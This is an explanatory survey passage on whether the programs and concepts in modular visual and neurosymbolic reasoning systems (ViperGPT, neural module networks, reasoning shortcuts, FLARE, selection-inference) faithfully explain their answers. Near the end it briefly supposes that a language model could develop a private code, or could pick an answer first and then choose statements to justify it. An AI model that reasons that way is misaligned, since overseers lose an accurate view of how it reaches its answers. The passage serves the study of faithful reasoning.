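Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023), in *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*, investigated how much of ViperGPT's performance comes from BLIP-2. The original system used a different selection of functions for each benchmark. When they gave it the full list of functions for every benchmark, its average advantage over BLIP-2 alone fell from 8.7 points to −0.8. With BLIP-2 as the only network, ViperGPT kept 95% of its performance on open-ended questions. They note that the generated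 programs often just call BLIP-2 once, but don't report how often.

Removing BLIP-2 would rule out this kind of wrapper, but it is hard to say how much performance would drop. ViperGPT kept 84% of its performance without BLIP-2 when another language model judged the answers. But its score on questions that need outside knowledge fell from 37.2% to 7.7% under the benchmarks' own scoring, which requires closer matches in wording.

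Common checks don't catch a wrapper. Surís and colleagues test a function by replacing its output with an uninformative default, for example by making `find` return the whole picture, and measuring how far performance drops. This shows whether the answer depends on the function. The one-line program's answer depends entirely on `simple_query`, so that function would count as essential under this test. Gao, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Fact*, keep only programs that return the right answer and argue that this guarantees faithful reasoning, but the one-line program passes whenever BLIP-2 is right. They then turn the records of these runs into prose and use it to train other models, which write ordinary chain-of-thought.

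Newer systems differ in how much they leave to the program. *VisualCoding* (October 2026) describes a system in which a model writes programs and revises them on training examples, after which the programs stay fixed. The system uses a program's answer only if checks find that the run is valid and the question is within the program's scope. An auditor can read such a program once, as with the reader of a concept bottleneck model, although the program may still call neural networks. In *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (2026), multimodal language models receive a description of what the vision tools found and reason from it to the answer themselves, so no interpreter computes the answer from that description.

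### Modules that don't do what their names say

ViperGPT's vision networks had learned their tasks before anyone connected them to a program. In the older *neural module networks*, the functions are small networks that learn as parts of the whole system, often only from whether the final answer is right. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the program is:

```
equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))
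```

The `find` module should give a high probability to every box in the picture that contains a dog, and `filter` should keep only the boxes with black dogs. But training rewards only a correct "true" or "false", so the modules can divide the work differently.

*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) measured how often this happens. The networks had to decide whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of photographs. For 536 examples, experts marked the boxes that each module should select. The networks received correct programs, so a poor score had to come from the modules. The score, F1, combines the share of selected boxes that are correct with the share of correct boxes that the module selects. The highest possible average was 0.89, because the detector that proposed the boxes missed some objects.

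| Version | Accuracy | Module score (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible `count` | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| `count` adds up the probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| `count` also merges overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, and modules receive only their own words | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| The same as the third, with `find` and `filter` pretrained | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

A developer who compared only accuracy would choose the first version, whose modules were the worst. Its `count` module received visual features of the boxes as well as their probabilities, so it could do the other modules' work. In one example, `find` assigned meaningless probabilities to most boxes and `count` still returned the correct number, three. A `count` that only adds up probabilities can't do this, so training has to improve `find`. (Simple addition has its own problem, since twenty boxes with a probability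 of 5% add up to one whole object.)

Information also leaked through the words. The network's representation of "dogs" included information about the surrounding words, so `find[dogs]` could look for black dogs, making `filter` redundant. Subramanian and colleagues fixed this by blanking out every word except the module's own. For the pretraining, they used another dataset for which they could work out the correct boxes. Even with both changes, the modules often selected the wrong boxes, especially for rare objects. `find` scored 0.71 on dogs and 0.05 on safety pins.

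They ran similar tests on questions about written passages and found a counterpart to the one-line program, a module called `extract-answer` that could predict the answer directly from the passage. Including it raised the answer score from 60.8 to 63.5, but also raised the other modules' average error from 6.9 to 9.5. Whenever the system chose this module, the others learned nothing from that question. In a version that also learned from example programs, training some modules on suitable intermediate outputs cut the error from 11.2 to 6.5, and the answer score rose slightly.

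### Right sums from wrong digits

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) shows that the problem remains even when only the first step is neural and everything after it is a fixed, correct program. In the paper's main example, a network reads two handwritten digits and a fixed rule adds them. The training examples are labeled with the sum but not with the individual digits.

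Suppose the training set has only two examples: a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5. The network reads each picture separately and always reads the same digit the same way. The table shows two ways of reading the digits that give both sums.

| Picture | Correct reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Sum of the first pair | 9 | 9 |
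| Sum of the second pair | 5 | 5 |

The second network gets every training sum right even though it misreads every digit. Given a 4 and a 2, it reads them as 3 and 4, so the output is 7 instead of 6. Marconato and colleagues call such a solution a *reasoning shortcut*. Two digits can sum to 9 in ten ways and to 5 in six ways, so 60 readings fit the training data, and 59 of them are shortcuts.

In general, let $\alpha$ be a way of reading the true concepts $g$, and let $\beta$ be the fixed rule. The number of readings that fit is

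$$\sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\big[\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}\big].$$

The correct reading always counts, so there are no shortcuts of this kind exactly when the total is 1. Several changes can reduce it:

- More varied examples help if they add new constraints. A pair of 2s with the sum 4 forces the network to read 2 correctly, and therefore 3 as well. A 4 and a 2 with the sum 6 then settle 4 and 5, and only the correct reading is left.
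- A second task on the same pictures can help too. If the network must also get the product right, four readings remain, because it can still swap the digits within each pair. If it must get the difference right instead, only one remains.
- Labels for some of the concepts work well. Labelling the 4s and the 3s is enough here, since the sums determine the rest.
- Training the network to rebuild the pictures from its readings prevents it from reading two different digits as the same one. That still leaves 36 of the 60.

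The network's structure also matters. If it reads both pictures together, it can read a 2 and a 5 as a 3 and a 4, even if the training data contain every possible pair. Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of system on all 100 pairs until they were almost perfectly accurate. Between 83% and 100% of them learned a shortcut when the network read both digits together, and none did when it had to read each digit separately.

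That was not enough when they trained on only 16 pairs, each with two even or two odd digits. One system scored 99.3 out of 100 on the sums but 0.2 on the digits. No single remedy worked for all three systems. Combining labels for some digits with a penalty for using the ten digits unequally raised the digit scores to 88.0, 41.5 and 98.6.

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, provide a solver-based way to check before training whether a task allows shortcuts. They prove that the problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In their example, the digits 0 to 3 form two pairs that each add up to 3, and every digit must have a different reading. Eight ways of reading the four digits fit these constraints, and fixing one digit's reading leaves two (the paper gives four). *Symbol Grounding in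 Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025, revised August 2026), still lists as an open problem how to find effective remedies that don't need costly annotation.

In a concept bottleneck model with leakage, the reader can learn to use extra information in the scores. Shortcuts are different because the reader is fixed and the values needn't carry anything extra. In the table, each digit has its own wrong reading, so the readings contain exactly as much information as the true digits. Every information-based measure of leakage would be zero, and so would concept accuracy. In the coin example, there was 1 bit of leakage but concept accuracy was perfect. A developer therefore has to check both leakage and concept accuracy.

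Concepts with wrong meanings do the most harm when someone reuses them for another task. Marconato and colleagues describe a car that must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. A network that reports pedestrians as red lights always stops correctly, although its explanation is wrong. If the same network then controls an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when there are people in the road. On real driving scenes, one of their systems scored 71.4 on the car's actions but 39.4 on the concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2.

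### A language model in place of the interpreter

Some questions are hard to turn into code, such as whether every part of an aloe vera plant tastes good. In Chain of Code, Python runs the lines it can, and a language model simulates the others by predicting their results. For example, the model might predict the result of a call to an undefined function `is_sarcastic`. Results are guaranteed to follow from the code only for the steps that Python runs.

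In *FLARE* (Arakelyan, Minervini and colleagues, 2024), the language model does every step. It writes a plan, then a program in the logic language Prolog, then an imitation of the record Prolog would produce while searching for an answer. Finally it states the answer, with the question and everything it has written still in its input. The program doesn't have to run, which helped models that couldn't reliably write working code. Lyu and colleagues' method, which needs a solver, scored zero on most of the benchmarks with three of the four models tested.

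To measure faithfulness, Arakelyan and colleagues run the programs in real Prolog afterwards and compare the real record with the simulated one. They score the match with ROUGE-Lsum, which is based on the longest sequences of words that the two records share in the same order, line by line. They also check whether the simulation uses facts that aren't in the program, which suggests that the model made them up, and whether it ignores facts that are in the program. Simulations that reached correct answers left fewer relations unused than those that reached incorrect ones (4.1% against 7.7%).

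Models with more similar records were also more accurate. But the comparison covers only programs that run, about 67% on average, and leaves out the programs that depend most on simulation. Similar wording is weak evidence that the answer is correct. A twenty-line record that is identical except for a wrong result in the last line still scores close to perfect. Even a perfect copy wouldn't show that the model took its answer from the record.

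Users don't always want a closer match, either. The programs that ran gave the right answer only 47% of the time, so a model that simulated them perfectly would often be wrong. FLARE lets the model recover from a bad program, but the program then no longer explains the answer.

### Restricting what each model receives

Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, also use language models for every step, but they restrict each model's input. Their system answers a question from a list of statements. One question is how to reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport, and the statements include that a runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes and that more pathways usually mean less congestion.

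| Step | What the model receives | What it can output |
|---|---|---|
| Select | question, statements, earlier conclusions | the numbers of some statements |
| Infer | the selected statements | one new conclusion |
| Decide whether to stop | question, latest conclusion | yes or no |
| Answer | latest conclusion, answer options | one of the options |

The selecting model outputs only statement numbers and ordinary code inserts the text, so the model can't invent a fact. The inferring model never receives the question, so it can't work out the answer directly and present it as a conclusion. The last step also omits the question, so the model has to match the conclusion to an option. Creswell and Shanahan trained each model separately and never on the accuracy of the whole system, so the models had little opportunity to develop a private code. The system correctly answered 78.1% of these science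 questions and 88.1% of a set of logic problems.

The selecting model still receives the question, so it could choose an answer first and then pick statements that lead to it. Each decision about whether to stop also carries up to 1 bit, and the model could continue until a conclusion matches the answer it has chosen. The inferring model might add something from memory that doesn't follow from the statements, but a user can catch this by reading that one step, since its whole input is visible. A restriction of this kind would also prevent ViperGPT's one-line program. If the vision network could receive only a short noun phrase such as "muffin", the program would have to do the division itself.
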